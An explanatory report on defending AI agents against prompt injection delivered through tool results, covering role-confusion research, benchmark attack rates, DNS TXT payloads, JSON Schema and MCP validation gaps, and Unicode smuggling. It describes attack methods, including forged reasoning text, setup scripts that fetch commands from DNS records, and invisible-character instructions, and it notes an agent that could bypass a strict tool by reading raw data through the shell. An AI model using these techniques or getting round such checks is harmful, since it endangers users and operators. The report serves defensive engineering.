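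A language model reads commands and data together, without first settling which is which. Escaping special characters does not prevent injection, because a payload can consist entirely of everyday words. A developer can put a tool result in quotation marks and add a warning not to obey it, but the model reads the marks and the warning in the same way as everything else. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the malicious commands it quotes. Like the attacks, the notice relies on agents following instructions in the text they read.

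Role markers look more promising, because outsiders cannot easily forge the reserved tokens. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell investigated how much models rely on these markers. They wrapped identical passages of non-conversational text in each of five role markers and used the results to build probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it has assigned to a passage. Since the passages were otherwise identical, the probes could only pick up the markers' effect.

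With these probes, Ye and colleagues found that a passage's marker and its writing style affected the same internal features, and that the features followed the style when the two conflicted. The text's position and a plain statement about who was speaking also had an effect. The model could therefore treat a passage that sounded like the user as the user's words, and give it the user's authority, whatever its marker.

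In one experiment, researchers attacked models with text written to resemble a model's private reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove that style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although both versions meant the same to a human reader. These figures apply to forged reasoning and don't estimate the success of payloads in DNS records or API responses. However, they suggest a difficulty for any check that judges free text by its meaning, since two strings with the same meaning can affect the model very differently.

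Ye and colleagues expect defenders to keep patching attacks one at a time until models can truly perceive roles. This is a claim about how the defence works, so it could hold even if models become much harder to fool.

### What training has achieved

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. Laboratories train them to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over anything in a tool result, and generate attacks to use in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red while preserving the model's ability to do legitimate tasks. In the company's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480.

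The security company Gray Swan runs a test built from attacks that people submitted to public competitions. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use, and aim to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or moving money. Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported rates for Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did best among other companies' models in that comparison. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

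Rankings between companies are only rough because the test setups differed. The GPT-6 Astra test included the model's safeguards, whereas Anthropic turned off its prompt-injection safeguards but left on other classifiers, which sometimes route requests to an older model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on November 9, so the September figures describe the previous version.

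Within fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Training was therefore least effective in computer use, where validation can also help least because a graphical screen has the least structure for a schema to check.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model resisted some scenarios almost completely and was weak in others. A reassuring average rate can therefore be quite misleading about a particular agent.

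The rates also depend on how new the attacks are. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a Gray Swan rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts for Opus 5 at its release. By September, the reported test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed how the test treated blocked requests, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference.

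Because results on fixed attacks can mislead, Anthropic also published results against a much stronger attacker. Gray Swan trained this automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. These probes are attack detectors, unlike the research probes that Ye and colleagues built. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking.

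| Model | Without probes | With probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically well placed, since a real one rarely gets to practise on the exact target and risks detection with every attempt. The Fable 5.1 figure covers two models, because a classifier for cybersecurity risks sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack without probes came through that older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the classifier could have diverted the requests that looked most like attacks.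 Customers get both models, so an attack can succeed through either one.

Defenses have held up better in more ordinary tests. Willison reports that in a test by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 attacks on three Claude models in Claude Code failed. The models were running in auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so training only partly explains the result. In a public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secrets. Willison finds this encouraging but still wouldn't let such an assistant do anything irreversible, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

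The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Because of training, known attacks now rarely succeed, but their success rate still rises with the attacker's persistence and skill. By contrast, a parameterised query gives the same protection on the thousandth attempt as on the first, and a field that accepts only numbers cannot hold a sentence, however persistent or skilled the attacker is.

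### The evidence on DNS

DNS can deliver a payload to an agent, and people have put text in DNS records that could serve as one. There is no evidence that an agent has obeyed such text.

In July 2025, a claim spread that DNS threatens chatbots, after DomainTools, which collects and analyses DNS records on a large scale, published *Malware in DNS* (2025). Its researchers searched TXT records for traces of hidden files and found a prank program split across hundreds of subdomains. They also found a command that would download further malicious software. The records dated mainly from 2021 and 2022. DomainTools noted that a command stored in a record has no effect until something on the victim's machine fetches and runs it.

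markjr (2025), in *Can DNS Be Used to Hack AI Chatbots?*, an article on the site of the domain-security company DomainSure, adds that the researchers had found TXT records containing strings usable for prompt injection. The article objects to the way the press presented this. News reports had described DNS as a way to attack chatbots, but never showed how any chatbot had been compromised through it, or whether one had. On markjr's account, DNS is just a medium, and an attacker can exploit it only after getting into the network some other way.

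The objection is right about the evidence, since malware in a TXT record needs a program already inside the system to collect it, but it is somewhat too strong about agents. An agent that investigates bouncing emails looks up TXT records as part of its normal work and puts them into its own context, so no earlier break-in is necessary. The DNS study showed that most resolvers would deliver the text intact. Whether the agent would then act on it depends on the model, and the rates for current models suggest that a crude attempt would usually fail.

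The evidence from web pages has a similar gap, since sightings of injected instructions show how often people try them but not how often they work. Unit 42 found such instructions on live sites and counted 22 techniques for building them into a page. One page, a fraudulent advertisement, carried hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. It ranked attacks by the attacker's apparent goal because it had little information about which ones worked.

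In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) showed that an error message from a newly downloaded project could lead the coding agent Claude Code to run the project's setup script. The script fetched a command from a DNS TXT record and the shell ran it, so the model never read the command.

Even strict validation of the model's input could not have found that payload, because it was never part of the input. The model read only a routine error message with a plausible remedy. Validating DNS data in the application would not have helped either, because the attacker wrote both the DNS record and the script that read it, and had no reason to add a check. In the DNS study, by contrast, honest programmers had forgotten the check and could add it later.

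Willison describes a related attack on Claude Code's auto mode, discovered by Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. A reader objected that this was not really prompt injection, since the model had not followed any malicious instruction, and Willison agreed. In some runs the model noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger advises running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no stored passwords or keys. These measures limit what the agent's programs can do, so they apply even when the model has read nothing suspicious.

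## What schema validation checks, field by field

Tool results often arrive as JSON, and developers usually describe what a JSON message may contain in a language called JSON Schema. A developer writes a schema once, and a general-purpose program called a validator checks every incoming message against it. How much this protects an agent depends on how tightly the schema restricts each field.

### How a validator works

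The software first parses the whole message as JSON. If parsing fails, the check ends. Otherwise the validator compares the parsed message with the schema and accepts or rejects it.

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for a future Internet standard, describes schema validation in terms of formal languages. A schema is a grammar, the messages that match it form a language, and a validator gives a single yes or no on whether the whole message belongs to that language. In one example, the schema requires a list of at least three points, each with an x and a y coordinate and nothing else. A list of two points, one of which has a z in place of its y, breaks three rules, any one of which is enough to reject it.

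A validator accepts or rejects a message without repairing it or guessing what the sender meant, and the agent's software has to act on the result. If the validator accepts the message, the software should keep using the parsed values instead of parsing the original bytes again, because a second parser might read those bytes differently, as some DNS resolvers did.

Developers write the rules with keywords. These matter most for injection:

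- **type** restricts a value to, for example, an integer, a string or a list.
- **enum** lists the permitted values, and the validator rejects any other.
- **minimum** and **maximum** set bounds on a number. JSON Schema sets none of its own, so without them a number can have any number of digits.
- **maxLength** limits the number of characters in a string.
- **pattern** requires a string to match a regular expression, which is a compact description of a set of strings.
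- **required** lists the fields that must be present.
- **additionalProperties** covers fields that the schema doesn't name. Setting it to false forbids them.

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines most of these keywords for version 2020-12 of JSON Schema. The keywords are much the same in the 2026 draft, which includes a warning to implementers not to adopt it yet in place of the established versions.

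### Defaults that leave a schema tolerant

The following schema, for a tool that looks up a domain's address, seems strict. The "ttl" (time-to-live) field is the number of seconds a resolver may cache the record.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ttl": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 604800 },
    "address": { "type": "string", "format": "ipv4" }
  },
  "required": ["ttl", "address"]
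}
```

A message can match this schema and still contain two paragraphs of English, one in an extra field and one in the address.

Validation checks a message only against the rules in the schema. This schema doesn't mention additionalProperties, so the extra field passes, as would any number of others with any content. A tolerant reader would ignore these fields, but software that copies the whole result into the context would pass them all to the model.

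The address gets through because validators often don't enforce "format". Wright and colleagues require validators to leave this check off unless someone turns it on, and even then a validator may accept every value. According to JSON Schema's *2019-09 Release Notes* (2019), the project stopped enforcing format by default because its inconsistent behaviour had frustrated many schema authors. In an optional mode, validators must check formats, but Wright and colleagues consider a minimal check enough for complicated ones. For email addresses, they give the example of rejecting a string with no @ sign. A validator that checked only this would accept a whole sentence with an @ sign in it.

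A developer can replace "format" with a pattern for an IPv4 address, but a regular expression matches if it fits any part of the string. Unless the developer anchors the pattern to the start and end of the string, the validator will accept a paragraph that contains an address.

A maxLength rule applies only to strings, so a field with a length limit and no type can hold a list or a nested object containing much longer text. By default, validators also ignore keywords they don't recognise, so a misspelled rule has no effect and produces no error. A developer can find most of these gaps by testing the schema with messages it should reject.

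### Recognising the whole input before acting on it

In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argue for exact input rules in general. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats the set of messages a program should accept as a formal language. The program must check that a complete message belongs to that language before doing anything else with it.

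Programmers usually check input with small tests spread throughout the code. Each test covers part of the message, and a programmer working on one function often can't tell what earlier code has checked. Attackers look for cases where the programmer assumes something the tests haven't checked.

Sassaman and colleagues propose three amendments to the robustness principle. The first is "Be definite about what you accept." The others are to define valid input as a formal language and generate the checking code from its grammar, and to keep the computing power needed to read input as low as possible.

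The advice about computing power follows from a result in the theory of computation. If a format is simple enough, a modest program can correctly decide whether any message is valid. In more complex formats, whether one part is valid depends on other parts. Typically, one field gives the length of the next, and an error in it makes the program misread everything that follows. For the most complex formats, validity is undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every message correctly. JSON Schema is mostly simple. Dusseault and colleagues compare it to a context-free language, one of the simpler classes, and note that a validator can check most rules without looking elsewhere in the message.

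Sassaman and colleagues accept some tolerance. They approve of the 1989 rule about unexpected error codes, because an unfamiliar number in a fixed-length field doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message.

Two of their observations anticipate the DNS study. They write that programmers tend to assume each layer of software passes on only well-formed data, and the developers of the sixteen applications assumed roughly this about the stub resolver. They also warn that "trust in data should only be based on recognition, not source authentication", which applies to DNSSEC because its signatures authenticate the source of the data.

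Complete recognition guarantees that a conventional program, if its checking code is correct, never acts on a message outside the language its programmer defined, so an attacker can't use malformed input to put it in an unplanned state. The program must still handle every valid message properly. The libspf2 mail library crashed on a valid explanation, so recognition would not have prevented the crash.

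Sassaman and colleagues do not discuss language models, but applying their argument to an agent shows where the guarantee ends. The grammar of a free-text field is exact, but it allows any sequence of characters. A validator for that grammar is trivial to write and never makes a mistake, but it accepts every input. A conventional program might then store or display the string, but a model reads it again as natural language and may follow instructions in it.

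Extending the guarantee to how the model interprets text would require defining the set of strings that the model will never treat as an instruction. Nobody has such a definition, and it would probably differ for each model and context. A model's context also has nothing like a parameterised query that could make up for this.

String fields are safe enough when the developer has written every allowed value. For example, a schema could use an enum to limit a weather service's description of conditions to thirty fixed phrases. An attacker who controlled the service could choose the wrong phrase but could not add a new one.

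### A DNS lookup tool, field by field

Suppose the agent investigating a supplier's bouncing emails has a DNS tool that returns a time-to-live, an IPv4 address, the name of the host that receives the domain's mail, and a TXT string. Suppose also that an attacker controls the supplier's domain and so can choose every value. The table gives the strictest rule for each field that would still let the tool do its job. It splits TXT records by whether the software knows what they are for.

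| Field | Strictest usable rule | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | An integer from 0 to a chosen maximum, such as one week | Choose a misleading number |
| IPv4 address | Four integers from 0 to 255, separated by dots | Point to any machine, including one on the user's own network |
| Mail host | The hostname rule, with a length limit | Point to a machine of the attacker's choice, or spell out words in the name |
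| TXT record known to hold a mail policy | The policy's own grammar, with no unknown terms | Authorise the wrong machines, or spell out words in domain names |
| Any other TXT record | A string with a maximum length | Write whatever fits |

The time-to-live is the easiest field to restrict. A limit of a week, or 604,800 seconds, might reject a few legitimate records, so a developer could set it higher. Most of the protection comes from requiring an integer, which can't contain a written instruction. A very short time-to-live can still let the domain's owner give a different address at the next lookup. Software that checks an address and then looks up the domain again before connecting may reach a machine it never checked.

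An IPv4 address has about 4.3 billion possible values, all of them numbers. The safest way to enforce the format is to convert the string into four integers and rebuild the address from those, so that none of the original text remains. The software can separately reject addresses reserved for private networks, but it can't determine from the format whether the address belongs to the supplier's mail server.

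The hostname rule excludes the spaces and quotation marks found in ordinary prose and in many payloads aimed at conventional programs. But it permits letters and hyphens, so an attacker, who chooses the name, can still use it to spell out an instruction. A model is probably less likely to follow an instruction in this form than one written as a normal sentence, though the rule can't ensure that. If the agent only needs to know whether the supplier uses a familiar mail provider, the software can compare the name with a list and give the model the result instead of the name.

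The hostname rule can also reject a useful value. A domain that accepts no email may publish a single dot in place of a mail host. The dot is not a hostname, but it would explain why the supplier's emails bounce. The developer should allow it as a special case, preferably by having the software translate it into a fixed value meaning "accepts no mail".

A validator needs to know a TXT record's purpose to check it strictly. Many domains use one to publish their policy on who may send their mail, in a format called the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). An SPF policy begins with a fixed version label, followed by terms from a short list, many of which include an address range or a domain name. A parser can check the whole policy against this grammar and reject it if any text doesn't fit, as Sassaman and colleagues recommend.

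Checking a policy against the SPF standard is still not strict enough for an agent. The standard allows unrecognised named settings in a policy so that people can extend SPF later, and it tells mail servers to ignore them. A mail server that does so is unaffected by any text in those settings, but a model given the whole policy would read it. The agent's software should reject or remove unknown settings. A policy can also refer to a second TXT record that contains a free-text explanation for rejected mail, and the software should not fetch that record for the model. Even then, an attacker can spell out words in the policy's domain names.

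For a TXT record with no known purpose, the software can do little more than limit the length and perhaps which characters are allowed. A length limit can still let an injected instruction through, since the payload in the Cline attack fit in a one-line title. Banning spaces or punctuation would break legitimate records and still allow readable words.

A developer can avoid some of this by replacing the general lookup tool with separate tools for particular purposes. If a tool returns only SPF policies, the software can apply the SPF grammar to its output, even though the DNS record type is the same. The agent then can't examine TXT records of any other kind. That limit seems reasonable for an agent that only diagnoses email problems, but it would make a general network assistant much less useful.

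### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which the agent's software (the client) calls tools offered by a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lets a server publish an output schema for each tool but doesn't require one. A server that publishes a schema must return structured results that match it. The specification recommends that clients validate those results but doesn't require it. Its security advice also calls for servers to sanitise their output and for clients to validate results before passing them to the model, but it doesn't define what either involves.

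The server writes the schema, so validating against it shows only that the server's output has the format the server declared. A hostile server can declare a schema that allows almost anything, and schemas from well-meaning servers are often loose too. In the specification's weather example, temperature and humidity must be numbers, but the description of conditions can be any string, and the schema doesn't forbid extra fields. A developer who wants protection from injection has to write a stricter schema for the client to use.

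The official Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) creates a tool's output schema from the type of data the tool returns. According to MCP's *Structured Output*, a tool that returns plain text gets a schema with one string field. Any text matches that schema, so the presence of an output schema doesn't show that anything useful is being checked. In another of the toolkit's examples, a tool returns a table of cities and temperatures. Its schema requires every temperature to be a number but accepts any string as a city name. The city names in this example come from the agent's own request. If they came from outside data, an attacker could put text there, and the developer would need to add the `propertyNames` keyword to restrict them.

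MCP is stricter about incomplete schemas. A schema can refer to another schema stored elsewhere, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software from automatically fetching that other schema over the network. If validation fails because the other schema is missing, the software should reject the schema that refers to it rather than accept any input.

A larger gap comes from the way MCP returns results. A tool can return both structured data and a text copy of it, but the output schema applies only to the structured data. The specification recommends including the same JSON in the text copy for compatibility with older clients, but in its example of a tool that lists users, the text copy is an English sentence. The specification doesn't require clients to check that the two copies agree, so a client could validate the structured data as recommended and still give the model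 unchecked text.

This depends on what each client does. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the source code of 19 open-source clients:

| What the client gives the model | Clients |
|---|---|
| Only the text copy | 10 |
| Only the structured data, if there is any | 4 |
| Both | 4 |
| Both, or the structured data alone if the text is empty | 1 |

When a server sends both copies, the text therefore reaches the model in 15 of the 19 clients. The four that drop it are Codex, fast-agent, Mastra and VS Code, although some of these handle results differently in other modes. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, a developer reports that ChatGPT also seems to use only the structured data. Dropping the text is safer only if the client has validated the structured data against a tight schema, because otherwise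 the model still reads an unchecked copy.

Servers built with the Python toolkit usually avoid a mismatch, because the toolkit validates the value and then generates the text copy from it. The client can't check whether a server works this way, but it can avoid a mismatch itself by discarding the server's text and generating its own from the values it has validated.

Often there is no structured data to validate. Of the 22 popular servers in the companion survey, also titled *Structured Content vs Content*, only three sent structured data and 18 sent text alone. The other, Supabase's, had output schemas in its code for every database tool but removed them before the client could see them. The servers were chosen partly to illustrate different designs, so these figures don't estimate how common each design is, but the sample includes the official servers of GitHub, Notion and Stripe.

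Eight of the text-only servers sent JSON as text, which a client could still parse and validate against its own schema. Ten turned their data into prose, Markdown or another readable form. The search service Tavily, for example, receives structured data from its own API and flattens it into text before sending it. Only the layout then marks the boundaries between fields, so text in one field could imitate the start of the next.

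The output schema also doesn't cover error messages, and the specification recommends that clients pass a tool's errors on to the model. Validation can create such errors, because validators often quote the message they rejected. In one of Dusseault and colleagues' sample reports, the error includes the name of the forbidden field. If the client passes such a report to the model, the model receives some of the attacker's text despite the validation. The Python toolkit's documented example handles this well. The model receives only a notice that the tool failed, and the details go into the server's log.

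### The cost of rejecting messages

The toolkit's example also shows the usual drawback of strict validation. A weather tool's output schema requires a temperature, a humidity and a description, but the service behind it stops sending the humidity. Every call to the tool then fails, even when the user only wanted the temperature. The documentation presents this as better than letting the model rely on an incomplete report. That seems right for a field the agent needs, but less so for one it never uses.

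Some results fail validation because the server never followed its own schema. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a user's report on Apple's developer forum, describes a server that published an output schema but returned only text. A strict client would reject every such result, although the text contained what the user had asked for. *Add ValidationOptions for lenient output schema validation* (lorenss-m, August 2025) proposed letting MCP clients replace these errors with warnings, because mismatches were breaking connections to real servers. Strict checking would have remained the default.

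A reviewer, ochafik, thought the option was reasonable because the specification only recommended validation, and asked how bad the mismatches were. But ochafik added that people often ignore warnings, so output that triggers only a warning "isn't really validated". For security, that objection is decisive, because a logged warning doesn't keep a payload away from the model. The proposal also has the drawback that RFC 9413 describes, since server developers have less reason to fix a mismatch that clients tolerate.

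Changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) create the same difficulty. Older versions allowed only a JSON object as structured data, but newer ones also allow a list or a single value. Its developers expected that older clients might reject the new forms, so they required servers using them to also send the text copy, which is not validated.

A developer can avoid much of this cost without giving attackers more room, because the common changes call for different responses:

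- **The provider adds a field.** The software can copy out only the fields it needs and discard the rest, so the agent keeps working.
- **The provider removes a field.** The software should reject the message only if the agent needs that field.
- **The provider adds a new value to a fixed list.** The software can replace any unfamiliar value with "other". The model then never reads the provider's new wording.
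- **The provider changes a number into text.** Here the software should reject the result until someone has looked at the change. Loosening the rule to accept any string would restore service quickly, but it would also turn a closed field into a free-text field.

A validator only accepts or rejects a message, so the developer has to write separate code to discard fields. That code builds a new, smaller message from the validated fields and gives only that message to the model.

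Rejection also gives attackers a way to disrupt an agent. If a tool returns twenty customer reviews in one message and one breaks a rule, rejecting the message loses the other nineteen. Anyone who can post a review could then disable the tool. Validating each review separately limits the loss to the faulty one. MCP already has a similar rule for tool definitions. When a definition has an invalid setting for network headers, clients that connect over HTTP must exclude that tool but can keep using the server's other tools.

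An agent may also respond to a rejected result by looking for the data elsewhere. If the strict DNS tool fails and the agent can run shell commands, it might look up the record with an ordinary command-line program and read the raw text. This would be sensible behavior, since agents are supposed to recover from errors. The check therefore works only if the developer applies it to every tool that can fetch the same data, or removes the tools that bypass it.

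## Normalising encodings and removing invisible characters

A schema's patterns and lists of permitted values compare strings, but the same text can be written as several different strings. In Unicode, for example, the letter Ç can be a single character or a plain C followed by a separate cedilla. The two look identical on screen, but a byte-by-byte comparison treats them as different strings. Web addresses and JSON allow further variants because both let a sender replace a character with a numeric code.

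Normalisation rewrites such variants into one standard form. How much this protects an agent depends on whether the payload relies on disguise.

### Decode, normalise, then validate

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that validate input before converting it to a standard form. In its example, a program that should return files from only one folder checks that the requested path starts with the folder's name, then simplifies the path. An attacker can pass the check with a path that starts in the permitted folder and then steps back out of it. Simplifying the path before checking it fixes the fault. MITRE also lists a product that searched web addresses for forbidden characters before decoding the addresses, so it missed any characters that the sender had encoded.

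MITRE's rule is to decode the input and convert it to the form the program uses internally before validating it. An agent's software would turn the bytes into characters, parse the JSON, normalise each string, and then check the result against the schema. Even a length limit must be checked after normalisation, because a string that passes earlier can grow past the limit. For example, one kind of normalisation turns a single Japanese symbol meaning "apartment" into the four characters that spell the word.

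MITRE adds that a program should not decode the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce dangerous characters after the check has finished. Programmers can find out how often a conventional program decodes its input, but a language model is less predictable because it can sometimes decode text by itself. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of agents that make payments, describes a scanner that detected look-alike letters, invisible characters and HTML character codes. It missed instructions in two standard text encodings because it did not decode them first. According to the study, to catch text encoded several times over, a scanner would have to decode it repeatedly until nothing changes and scan the result each time.

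This is compatible with MITRE's rule if the software only inspects the decoded layers. Passing them to the model would give it a more readable copy of the payload. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until the software has explicitly reclassified it.

### Parser differentials

A parser differential occurs when the program that checks some data and the program that uses it read the same bytes differently. Some DNS resolvers created one by verifying a signature and then misreading the name.

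A model's tokeniser is the last decoder in the chain, and it accepts characters that a screen can't display. People who approve tools or review logs also check the input, but they see only what the screen shows. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, recommends that approval dialogs show exactly what the model will receive, with a visible placeholder for any character the screen can't display.

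The same gap can affect commands that an agent proposes to run. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026), Anthropic fixed a fault in its coding agent that let tabs or invisible characters hide part of a command from the approval dialog. A user could have approved a command without seeing all of it.

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* reports that models and programming languages can interpret the same characters very differently, so the cleaning code can introduce a mismatch of its own. Java stores some characters as two halves. When a filter removes a hidden character in a single pass, unpaired halves on either side of it may join to form another hidden character. AWS's Java code therefore repeats the removal until the text stops changing, and also deletes unpaired halves. Python doesn't store characters this way, so one pass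 is enough. A developer who copies a filter from one language to another could lose the protection without noticing.

### What the Unicode normal forms merge

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normal forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC merges spellings that represent the same character and should always look the same. It splits characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines the parts where a single character exists. NFKC also merges characters that differ in style, width or position.

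| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| C followed by a separate cedilla | Ç | Ç |
| The ohm sign | The Greek letter omega | The Greek letter omega |
| The joined letters "ﬁ" as one character | No change | f and i |
| 10⁵ | No change | 105 |
| A Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin a | No change | No change |
| An invisible joining character | No change | No change |

The Unicode Consortium suggests NFKC for loose matching, which ignores small differences, but warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For example, NFKC changes 10⁵ to 105, as the fourth row of the table shows, so an agent would read a quantity almost a thousand times too small. NFKC suits fields with a restricted set of characters, such as product codes, while NFC is safer for prose.

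Joining two normalised strings can produce text that needs normalising again, for example when the first ends in a letter and the second begins with a combining accent. This can happen when an agent's software assembles a prompt from several fields. An older Unicode library may also leave a recently added character unchanged when a current one would normalise it. The checker and any later program that normalises the text should therefore use the same Unicode version, or the checker should reject characters that its version doesn't include.

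Neither form merges look-alike letters from different alphabets, because Unicode treats them as different letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, uses a separate table to replace look-alikes.

A longer table of look-alike characters reverses more substitutions but can cause more false positives. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured this trade-off, also on detectors of AI-written text. A table of 47 pairs reversed 61.8% of the substitutions and did not raise false positives in any of the nine detectors. Unicode's own much longer list reversed 98.0%, but it made four of them wrongly flag more human writing as AI-written. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would also garble a Russian document, which is a problem for an agent that reads several languages. One of the filters in *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of attacks and defences for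 language models, limits the damage by replacing Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin words.

### Removing invisible characters

Unicode classes many invisible characters as default-ignorable, so software that doesn't support them should display nothing. Some join neighbouring letters, mark where a line may break or control the direction of text. Unicode normalisation generally leaves invisible characters in place, so removing them is a separate step. Rashidi's test filter applied NFKC normalisation before searching for suspicious keywords and still missed an instruction written in invisible characters.

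Developers can't rely on a definitive list of invisible characters, because visibility depends on the program displaying the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a plain-text table. Of these, 130 had no visible effect, but according to the paper, other browsers and editors may show some of them.

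Filters can also interfere with each other. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, replaces control characters with a visible symbol, then removes zero-width characters and those that change text direction, and labels lines that imitate role markers. It then inserts its own zero-width character to stop outside text from closing a quoted block early. A later filter that removed zero-width characters would undo this last protection. The framework isn't presented as a complete defence against prompt injection.

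### How often models follow text that people cannot see

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. A model counted as complying if its output contained only the hidden answer. The tests used two families of invisible characters, and in some runs the model could execute Python code. The table gives average compliance.

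| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page. In three of the four conditions behind them, the developer's instructions contained a hint, ranging from a notice that hidden text was present to complete decoding rules. Someone who controls only a web page can't change those instructions. Without a hint, compliance was at most 1.1% for models that couldn't execute code and 0% to 11% for those that could. With hints and code execution, it reached 98% to 100% in the most susceptible combinations.

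Code execution mattered because it let a model decode the hidden text with a short program. Coding agents can normally run code, so an attacker only has to get the hint to the model. A hostile tool supplier could put the hint in a tool description, which makes supplied tools a greater concern here than web pages.

A model that follows a hidden instruction to give a wrong trivia answer, which is harmless, might well refuse a dangerous one. When Graves also tried wording typical of injection attacks, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced all five models tested, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

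Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested how much cleaning helps. They built a collection of 6,200 pages styled like social media, half with visible injected instructions and half with hidden ones. Open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions using pages retrieved from it, with a prompt telling them not to follow instructions in those pages. The table shows attack success rates for two of the five instruction placements tested, and the average over all five.

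| Placement | No cleaning | Unicode cleaning | HTML cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 4.2% |
| Hidden passages in the page's HTML | 34.0% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Average of five | 24.9% | 21.3% | 13.1% | 4.7% |

Unicode cleaning, which combined NFKC with the removal of control characters, cut attacks that used zero-width characters by two-thirds. It barely affected passages hidden by the page's formatting, because those passages consist of ordinary letters. HTML cleaning did the reverse. The last column also reflects a rule that every sentence in the answer must cite a retrieved passage, so cleaning accounts for only part of that result.

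Unicode cleaning added only about 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second. Using both kinds of cleaning reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

### What vendors remove

Published tests of commercial products mostly report only whether each one is vulnerable. Android Authority reported in October 2025 that the researcher Viktor Markopoulos had found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek susceptible to instructions in invisible characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protections. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributed the difference to some form of input cleaning and reported that Google did not plan a fix.

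A filter for one class of invisible characters may not cover another. The security company FireTail (2026) tested an attack that used a second class. The attack worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but not on DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude or Meta's assistant.

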